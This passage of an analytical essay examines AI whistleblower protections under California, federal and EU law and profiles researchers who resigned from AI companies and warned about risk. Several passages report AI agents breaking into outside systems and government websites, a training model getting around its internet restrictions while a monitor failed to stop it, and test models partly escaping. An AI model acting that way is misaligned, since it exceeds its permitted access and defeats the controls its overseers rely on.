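On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill. Their short announcement doesn't mention the whistleblower amendment. The House published a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. The amendment will protect whistleblowers only if Congress passes a final bill that contains it and the president signs that bill.

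The Great American AI Act is a much broader bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower terms. Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the stronger proposal, but they give the draft partial credit for protecting reports inside and outside the company, accepting reports based on a reasonable belief, and restricting forced arbitration. Like the other bills, it would cover only people the company pays. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it competes with many other proposals. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills on the industry in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

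### European rules

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and its member states have put it into national law. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

The directive protects a much wider group than the American laws and bills do. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed people, volunteers, and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues who help someone report. But it doesn't apply in Britain, so Google DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on British law.

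A worker can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, including conduct that technically complies with the rules but defeats their purpose. She can use an internal channel, which every company with at least 50 workers must provide, or go straight to the authorities. A company has seven days to acknowledge an internal report and another three months to tell her what it has done.

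Unlike the American laws and bills, the directive sometimes protects a person who goes to a newspaper. She qualifies if she reported to the authorities and they did not take appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. She can also go directly to the public if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach or would expose her to retaliation.

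If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, a court must presume that the punishment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. National law sets the compensation. Contracts can't remove these rights, and a person isn't liable for revealing confidential information if they needed to reveal it to expose the breach.

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with AI companies can use it to send documents anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised the office on the tool, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI.

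#### Could the tester use the European rules?

If the tester worked in Paris, her report would still have to concern a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include losing control of a model, but it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could disagree about whether her test falls under that exemption.

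The uncertainty may help her, because the directive protects someone who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the rules covered it. A court could decide that the exemption applied and still find that she had reasonable grounds to think it didn't. If the Act clearly exempted such tests, she would have no protection, however dangerous the test was.

A tester in San Francisco could also report through the AI Office's tool if her company sells models in Europe. But if the company fired her for reporting, she would probably have to rely on American law.

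### The tester's position under each law

The table assumes the tester reports after her manager has ordered the test to go ahead. The answers would be nearly the same under the defence-bill amendment as under S. 1792.

| Law | Report to her manager | Report to a regulator | Report to a newspaper | If she has already resigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the test risks a catastrophe above the threshold or that the company is breaking SB 53, for example by ignoring its published framework | Same as for the manager | Not protected | Probably not protected, because the law covers "an employee" |
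| S. 1792 (not law) | Probably protected | Probably protected | Not protected | Former staff are covered, so the answers barely change |
| EU directive and AI Act (in force) | Protected if she reasonably believes the test breaches the AI Act | Same as for the manager | Protected only if she also meets the conditions for going public | Former staff are covered, so the answers don't change |

A covered employee under SB 53 probably loses that status when she resigns, so it matters whether she writes to the attorney general before or after. Even if she reports afterward, a court might still refuse to enforce a contract she signed while she was covered.

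S. 1792 would cover a researcher who quit voluntarily, but its main remedies, reinstatement and double back pay, would do little for her. She can hardly ask for a job back after choosing to leave it, and she would get no back pay if she had lost no wages. The bill could still help if the company blacklisted her or punished her in another way that caused a loss she could prove.

None of this stops the test. California's attorney general can pass her report to other officials and can seek fines if the company has broken SB 53, but the law gives no one the power to halt a lawful test. S. 1792 would protect her job, but whichever agency she told would have to deal with the danger. The European Commission has more power. It can demand information about a general-purpose model and restrict the model if the company has broken the rules, but it would be unlikely to do so by Thursday.

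### Gaps in the bills

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but identify three gaps.

The bills help people only after they have spoken. A company couldn't enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could keep asking staff to sign agreements that appear to forbid such reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are. The gap is odd because the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) gave the chilling effect of such agreements as a reason for introducing S. 1792.

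Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it a violation to use contract terms that impede whistleblowing. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already bans frontier developers from adopting contracts that prevent protected reports. But its fines of up to $1 million don't apply to the whistleblower chapter, so an employee would normally have to sue to enforce the ban.

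#### Outside testers

The bills also leave out people the company doesn't pay. Outside evaluators and academics run some of the most important safety tests, and they depend on the company for access to its models. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an evaluation group who discovers that a developer has published only its favourable results. The developer isn't her employer, and such partnerships often involve no payment, so it could cut off her access without breaking the law.

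Sayidali and colleagues propose to protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would cover invited testers but not a student who probes a public chatbot at home. Retaliation would be hard to prove, because a company can end a partnership for many reasons, and they accept that breaking the terms of access can be a fair one. An evaluator who had published a critical report would have to show that the company ended the partnership because of it.

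#### Equity

S. 1792 doesn't mention equity, although equity can be half of an AI researcher's pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44–57% of it in equity. They think courts would probably let an employee recover vested shares and might count unvested ones as lost pay. But there is little case law, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages.

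Suppose a researcher earns $280,000 a year in salary and the same amount in shares, and her company fires her for making a report. She wins her case two years later, by which time the shares have tripled in value. She has lost $560,000 in salary and shares now worth $1.68 million, a total of $2.24 million. If back pay covers only salary, she gets $1.12 million even after it is doubled, which is half of her loss. Sayidali and colleagues want a sentence that explicitly makes taking back equity a form of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would also add equity to the definition of back pay. This researcher would need the second change more, because she lost shares that had not yet vested.

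#### Presumptions, visas and going public

Among other changes, Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company shows otherwise. California already has a similar presumption. It works well for an employee who reports once. But a safety researcher who raises concerns every week would always be within the 90 days, so the company would have to justify any action against her for as long as she worked there. That may be acceptable, but Congress should make that choice deliberately.

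They would also let a foreign employee stay and work in the United States for up to two years if a company's retaliation endangered her visa. The protection would begin when she filed a credible complaint, because her visa could run out before she won. This would remove a strong reason to stay silent, but it would also give someone about to lose a job for ordinary reasons a motive to file a weak complaint. Much would therefore depend on how officials judged credibility.

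Finally, they would protect someone who went public after other channels had failed, or when the danger was imminent and serious. This resembles the European rule and the fourth demand in the Right to Warn letter. It would give the tester some protection if she called a newspaper on Wednesday night, but she would still have to persuade a court that 6 partial escapes in 40 runs were an imminent danger.

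### Rewards, anonymity and an AI whistleblower office

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large successful cases, and some researchers want a similar scheme for AI. Money can make up for a damaged career. It also seems to motivate people, since it played some part in 27% of the 30 famous cases described earlier, even though few of those whistleblowers could have claimed a reward.

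Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would work badly for AI unless the fines were much larger. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a reward on the SEC's scale would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Gitau and colleagues propose federal fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for retaliation. If fines for dangerous conduct were that high, a company with $5 billion in revenue could pay $50 million, and the whistleblower could receive $5 million to $15 million.

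The tester would get nothing in either case, because her company has broken no law and there is no fine to share. Rewards based on fines may also tempt people to wait until a violation is large enough to be worth reporting, and delay could be very harmful if a model is about to escape. A government could instead pay fixed sums for reports that led a company to fix a serious danger, but officials would then have to decide how serious each danger had been.

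Anonymity costs much less and could help people who report dangers that break no law. An employer can't retaliate against someone it hasn't identified. But if it guesses correctly and fires her for another stated reason, she will have to prove that it knew she made the report, which would be easy if she had signed it. One compromise is for the employee to give her name to an official but not to the company.

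She may also want to check her evidence before she tells anyone. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, runs a service called Third Opinion that lets people at AI companies anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The tester could ask whether such an escape rate is alarming without naming her company or the model. This could prevent some mistaken reports and give her more confidence in a sound one.

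A dedicated AI whistleblower office could combine these functions. It would employ people who understood technical evidence, keep whistleblowers' identities secret, pay any rewards and pass urgent warnings to an agency that could act. It would also provide the clear point of contact that Saunders asked the Senate for. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends requirements for the agency that receives reports as well as protections for the people who make them.

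The case for an office is strong if some other agency has the power to respond. Without such an agency, the office's staff might agree with the tester's report but have no means of delaying the test. The office would also need experts from a small field in which the companies pay far more than the government. Many of these experts would have worked for those companies or hope to, so a nervous employee might wonder how independent they were.

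### False reports, cost and trade secrets

A company might object that employees will make false or trivial reports, perhaps to protect themselves from dismissal. The laws deal with this partly by requiring a reasonable belief. The EU directive also requires member states to punish people who knowingly report false information. The aviation procedure that S. 1792 borrows is milder. It lets the Department of Labor charge someone who makes a frivolous complaint at most $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees.

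None of these laws forces a company to accept an employee's view. If the tester is wrong, the company has lost the time it spent looking into her report, but it could still have run the test. A more serious problem arises when a manager has good reasons to dismiss someone who recently reported a concern. He may keep a poor employee because he fears a lawsuit, which is hard on a small safety team. Good performance records would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

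LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues that whistleblower laws place little burden on industry, and notes that some prominent opponents of California's earlier AI safety bill approved of SB 53. The argument is convincing for SB 53, because companies with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford the notices, internal channel and monthly updates it requires. It is less convincing for S. 1792, which would apply to businesses of any size that use AI and would let their staff seek double back pay from a jury. Congress could limit the bill's clause on dangers to companies that develop advanced models and keep the clause on illegal conduct as broad as it is now.

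Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a report about an unreleased model may contain information that competitors or foreign governments would want. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, think careful drafting can avoid the problem. SB 53 is a fairly good example. It protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, exempts those reports from public records requests, and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

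S. 1792 is looser because the tester could send her report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill doesn't require the member to keep it confidential. The Constitution protects members from being sued for what they say in debate, so one of them could read out the details of an unpatched weakness there with no legal risk. A secure intake office for Congress, with staff who could remove dangerous details before members saw them, would reduce the risk of public disclosure without narrowing what employees may report.

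## Researchers who resigned and then warned

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people's jobs, so they do little for a researcher who has already quit, but her employer can no longer fire her for what she says. Since 2023, several people at leading AI companies have resigned and then warned the public. They include a 75-year-old scientist near the end of his career and a 27-year-old who left two months before he was due to receive his first shares. Their warnings differed widely, and few revealed anything specific about their employers.

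### Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023

Hinton helped to develop the methods that companies use to train neural networks. He had worked at Google since 2013, when it bought his start-up, and the New York Times reported his resignation on 1 May 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that he left specifically to speak freely about risk. Hinton denied leaving to criticise Google, and wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He also told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire.

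Geoffrey Hinton's warning was news because he had changed his mind about how soon AI might be smarter than people. He had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, and now he thought it might come much sooner. One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and immediately share it with the others, which people can't do. He has since put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10% to 20%. He disclosed no company secrets, and anyone could examine his argument without seeing Google's systems. People listened because of his standing in the field and because he was warning about the technology he had spent his career developing.

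Hinton probably had less to lose by resigning than most researchers would. He was close to retirement, his reputation didn't depend on Google, and he could sell any vested Alphabet shares on the open market. Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, thanked him and said the company remained committed to "a responsible approach" to AI.

Later that month Hinton signed a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it too.

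### Jan Leike, May 2024

Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human goals and values. He and Ilya Sutskever led the superalignment team, and both resigned in mid-May 2024, just after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model. Lichtenberg counts both departures as safety-motivated, but Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike, by contrast, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted part of that line in their headline: *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

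Leike also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities, and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The claim about computing power was new and fairly specific. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Outsiders couldn't check whether the company was keeping this promise, because they knew neither the total nor the team's share. Leike's complaint gave reporters a reason to ask, and Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the 20%.

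Leike gave up his job and any unvested equity, though the amount isn't public. He may also have been risking his vested equity. He posted his criticism on 17 May, the same day Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI was using exit agreements to forbid such criticism.

Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team and moved its work into other groups. At the end of May it set up a new safety committee of the board, which included Altman, and Leike joined Anthropic the same day. Several more researchers left over the summer. Fortune (2024) names eight, including the co-founder John Schulman. Most of them made no public complaint, and people also leave start-ups for better offers.

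Leike's criticism deserves more weight than a general remark about culture because he ran the team that was short of computing power. But he was also a party to a dispute over resources. Heads of research teams often think they have too few, and he soon went to work for a competitor. His complaint is easier to judge because the company had set its own standard by publicly promising 20%.

### Miles Brundage, October 2024

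Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, and his team studied how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. He had worked there for more than six years, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He said that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier company, nor the world was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

Brundage's warning about readiness sounds more damning than he meant it to. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* distinguishes being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He wrote that being on track depends on safety and security culture, on regulation and on how hard the technical problems turn out to be, and he thought recent additions to OpenAI's board were a step in the right direction. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, combined news of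 his departure with Suchir Balaji's copyright allegations. A reader who saw only the headline might have expected an accusation, which Brundage had hardly made.

He left mostly because he wanted to work more independently and publish more freely. OpenAI reviewed what its staff published, and he thought some limits of that kind were reasonable, but they had become too much for him. This modest piece of inside information suggests that the public was hearing less than it might have from one of OpenAI's best-known policy researchers, whose job was to think about the public interest.

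OpenAI said it supported Brundage's decision to leave, and he wrote that it had offered him funding and early access to models for his future work. He gave up his position and any unvested equity. The company disbanded his team and moved its members elsewhere. Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

### Five other resignations, 2024 to 2026

Rosie Campbell, who worked on Brundage's team, announced her departure about a month after he did. She wrote that some changes at OpenAI over the previous year had unsettled her, and that, with the team gone, she could do more for safe AGI from outside.

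Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of work on safety and publicly explained why in January 2025. He called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025) and wrote that no company had solved alignment. He objected more to the race between companies than to anything OpenAI alone had done.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. His resignation letter warned that the world was "in peril" from AI and several other crises. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions.

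Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing the model's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), she feared that the company would drop these promises once it depended on the revenue, as she thought Facebook had dropped its own.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned in March 2026, led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware and was not a researcher. She objected to the company's agreement with the Pentagon. PC Gamer's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns* quotes her concerns about "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

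Journalists tended to treat these departures as one story, although the people leaving had different concerns. A ban on advertising would have satisfied Hitzig but done nothing to address Adler's concerns, and Kalinowski thought AI had an important role in national security. CNN (2026) described Sharma and Hitzig as part of a wave of staff who were "loudly ringing the alarm bell" as they left. By March some reporters were tired of such stories, and Gizmodo began its article on Kalinowski by supposing that another loud resignation from OpenAI would shock nobody.

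### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Coxon was a pretraining researcher. He worked on the first and largest stage of building a model, when it learns from huge quantities of data. He had done this for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and said the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

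In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were trapped in a race because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. Few people have worked on the core models of both companies, so his comparison is useful, but it is an impression formed in only four months.

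The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not cite any secret test or broken promise.

#### What he gave up

Equity at Anthropic starts to vest only after six months, so Coxon left with none. If his grant had the usual four-year vesting schedule, he would have received an eighth of it by staying two more months. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which probably cost him more than the lost shares.

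"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. This answers the common suspicion that people at AI companies exaggerate how powerful the technology is in order to raise the value of their shares. He did keep his equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so he might have gained from hurting Anthropic. But he attacked OpenAI in the same posts, and his OpenAI shares would probably have lost value too if governments had done what he seemed to want.

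#### The reach of the posts and the reply

The posts probably reached fewer than the 100 million people that Huamani reported for the first night, because X counts views and one person can account for several. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), put the count at 169 million views by 13 September. Sharma's letter had drawn roughly 1 million views in its first two days.

Anthropic issued no corporate response on the first day, though some of Coxon's former colleagues there endorsed parts of his account. Then Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," but he intended to keep building, more slowly. The blog concludes that the two men had never disagreed about the facts, which seems mostly right. They differed over whether a company that believes the risk is real should keep building and try to manage it, or stop building.

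A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon had urged other staff to reconsider their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but he gave legislators no proposal to vote on. The lack of a proposal doesn't make his warning wrong, but it makes his influence on what came next harder to trace, because no measure adopted that month was recognisably his.

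### The political aftermath of September 2026

A great deal happened in the three weeks after Coxon's posts. The order of the main events is clear, mostly from *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but it doesn't show how many of them his posts caused.

| Date | Event | Evidence of a link to Coxon |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into outside systems, and pause some work; more than 1,300 staff across the industry ask for tools to slow AI development | None, since he had not yet resigned |
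| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident; California's governor signs bills on independent AI evaluators and auditors | None; the legislature had already passed the bills |
| 9–10 September | American and British politicians call for action | Strong, because they spoke within about 48 hours of his posts |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay that calls for a slowdown; Altman promises to match Anthropic's commitment | Some, because Amodei commented on Coxon by name |
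| By 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents reached government websites, and pauses training of its most capable models | Weak; the incidents are a sufficient reason |
| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns | Weak |
| 29 September | Company leaders sign a safety accord with President Trump | Weak |

The strongest evidence of Coxon's influence comes from the first two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on "out-of-control" models. Lichtenberg found no comparable bipartisan response to earlier resignations. But the effect was limited. Senator Bernie Sanders had already been working on a bill to pause AI development, and Republicans blocked an attempt that month to rush two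 other AI safety bills through the Senate.

It is harder to judge whether Coxon's resignation influenced Amodei's essay. Amodei wanted all AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and he promised outside evaluators access from within Anthropic. The essay appeared four days after the resignation, and a large company rarely settles a commitment like that so quickly. Anthropic had also said, before Coxon left, that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. Amodei may well have been writing the essay already. Coxon could still have affected when he published it and how much he called for or promised, but only people at Anthropic would know.

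Altman agreed the same day. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis praised the essay without making similar promises. A week later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

#### The incidents with AI agents

The obvious rival explanation is that AI systems had been breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins about a week later, and the disclosures continued through September. By the end of that month, the known targets included American and Australian government websites. A politician could describe these break-ins to voters in a sentence. The companies also had a practical reason to stop training, because they needed to find out how their models had escaped.

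The White House's behaviour fits this explanation better. If Coxon's posts had persuaded Trump, he would probably not have called the warnings about AI a "hoax" that month, or promised on 19 September not to hinder the industry's growth. The accord came ten days after that promise, after OpenAI's agents had been found on government websites. It was a voluntary commitment by the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump may have signed for reasons unrelated to the posts or the break-ins, such as wanting to head off regulation.

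Lichtenberg offers another explanation, that the public had turned against the industry over data centres. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Opinion had shifted in February and March, around the time of Sharma's letter and well before Coxon's posts. People who resent an industry are presumably readier to believe bad news about it. But someone who objects to a data centre because of the electricity bill has no particular reason to fear extinction, so this can explain only part of the response.

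Chance probably mattered too. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which large account shares a post first. Because it can spread false claims as well as true ones, the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

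Most likely, the break-ins gave politicians and executives a reason to act, and Coxon's posts made it harder for them to delay. OpenAI would probably still have paused its training without him. It is less likely that senators from both parties would have suddenly taken an interest, because the break-ins had already been public for weeks.

### David Robinson, October 2026

On 3 October The Atlantic published an essay by Robinson called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the rules for testing models for severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

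Robinson criticized OpenAI's "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards when they appear. He argued that this approach is bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures get worse as the models become more capable. He quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and who saw a real risk of an irreversible loss of control in the near future. If Christiano is right, one of those failures may be impossible to fix. Robinson wrote, "The time for trial and error is over," and Reuters quoted the line in the headline of its report, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

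He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also wanted better alignment science before anyone built much more capable models. The comparison with aviation makes his argument look a little stronger than it should, since flying became safe partly because investigators studied a great many crashes, a disciplined form of trial and error. But his main point still holds, because no single crash could end aviation.

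#### Old incidents and one new detail

According to a full account of the essay by the Chinese technology site ifanr, most of Robinson's evidence came from incidents that the companies had reported themselves. For example, after OpenAI tightened its controls following the attack on Hugging Face, a model in training still got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff. Robinson also mentioned that Anthropic had switched off some of its own safeguards by mistake.

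Robinson's new detail was that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he wrote, he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk management. OpenAI may still have employed such people, but Robinson oversaw the safety reports for a dozen launches and should have come across any who had much influence over safety there. OpenAI could easily have answered him by naming one.

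An OpenAI spokesperson answered a different charge, that of haste, by saying that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had just done both, so the reply is fair on that point, but Robinson could say that a company which pauses after its agents have reached government websites is still working by trial and error.

#### The reaction to the essay

Robinson's essay was restrained in tone, and he described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. The reaction on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, was less restrained, and many of the 146 comments that ifanr counted were about his money. One reader joked that he had earned enough from AI to say what he liked about it. Elsewhere, someone proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. What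 Robinson gave up by leaving isn't publicly known.

Disclosure of that kind would be useful, and Coxon had gone some way towards it. But it wouldn't settle whether Robinson was right, because the monitoring system failed to stop the model regardless of his wealth. One of his defenders argued similarly that in America only people with money can afford to speak, and that this doesn't make what they say false. Others suspected a publicity stunt before OpenAI sold shares to the public, but telling investors that the company was careless would be a strange way to promote it.

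A week later, Robinson repeated in an interview with NPR that OpenAI's culture was "broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

### Facts, judgements of culture and forecasts

A statement by someone who has resigned can contain a specific fact about the employer, a judgement of its culture or conduct, or a general forecast about AI. Many contain more than one. The table counts a fact only if it was new and someone could in principle check it.

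| Person | New specific fact | Judgement of the employer | General forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | None | Google had acted responsibly | AI may soon surpass people |
| Leike | His team was short of computing power | Products came before safety | Machines smarter than people are dangerous to build |
| Brundage | Arguably, that publication review limited what he could write | OpenAI was not ready for AGI | The world was not ready either |
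| Campbell | None | Recent changes were unsettling | None |
| Adler | None | Little about OpenAI in particular | The race may outrun work on alignment |
| Sharma | None | Values were hard to live by at work | The world is in peril |
| Hitzig | None | Advertising would erode OpenAI's promises | Chatbots could manipulate their users |
| Kalinowski | None | OpenAI had thought too little about military use | None |
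| Coxon | None | Neither company was acting responsibly | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| Robinson | He met no colleagues from established safety professions | The culture was careless | Failures will get worse |

Of the ten, only Leike and Robinson clearly revealed a new fact, though Brundage may have too. Someone else might also count Kalinowski, for example, whose complaint implies something about how OpenAI made its decision. Even on a generous count, most of the ten told the public nothing about their employer that a regulator could investigate. None of them published a test result or an internal document. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose refusal to sign helped to expose OpenAI's exit agreements, did more than nearly all of them to bring such information to light.

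Confidentiality agreements, which still apply after a person leaves, explain only some of this. Hitzig objected to a policy that OpenAI had announced, and Coxon said he had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic to report.

Being an insider matters more for some claims than for others. Only someone inside OpenAI could have known that Leike's team lacked computing power. Working at a company also helps someone judge its culture, though colleagues with the same experience may disagree. Inside experience helps least with forecasts. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent already gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of it. Coxon was reporting from inside when he said he believed his colleagues were frightened, but researchers elsewhere had been discussing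 the danger itself for years.

More specific warnings have not drawn more public attention. Coxon's posts drew about 28 times as many views as Leike's, even though Leike's referred to a promise that reporters could check.

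## Staff who spoke publicly while still employed

Hours after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two people who still worked there publicly agreed with much of his warning. That July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter about the same danger. Researchers can sometimes speak out without resigning first, but these employees said only certain kinds of things.

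### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web quotes his view that the company, despite its efforts, does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and may not be on course to find one. According to TechSpot, he thought the risk from current models was low but worried about what might follow once AI could improve itself.

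Marks leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team. Nolan reports that Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that employees were more concerned the more senior they were, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

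By early December, nobody had reported that Anthropic punished either man. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, says no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's post. Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was about to join Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He said he had shown the post to the company's communications staff but was speaking only for himself. It is unclear whether Hubinger or Marks also checked with the company first.

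Hubinger's post was less rebellious than it looked. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei, his chief executive, had already put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%. Neither Hubinger nor Marks is reported to have repeated Coxon's accusation that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Firing either of them that week would also have been especially damaging to Anthropic, because tens of millions of people were reading Coxon's posts and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Their experience is good evidence that senior Anthropic staff can say they fear extinction, but weak evidence of what would happen to someone whose criticism the company rejected.

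### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need to buy time, but competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

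The AI workers did not yet ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies wanted a neutral way to verify that everyone was slowing down and to hold everyone to the same rules.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day the organisers published it. A copy of the list made that day shows that 867 people gave their names and 267 did not (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The shares of staff in the table are estimates by Andrew Trask, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi). These shares are rough because Trask took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn.

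| Company | Signers on the first day | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10% | Endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3% | Endorsed the letter |
| Google | 191 | 2% of Google DeepMind | No immediate reply to CNN |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment |

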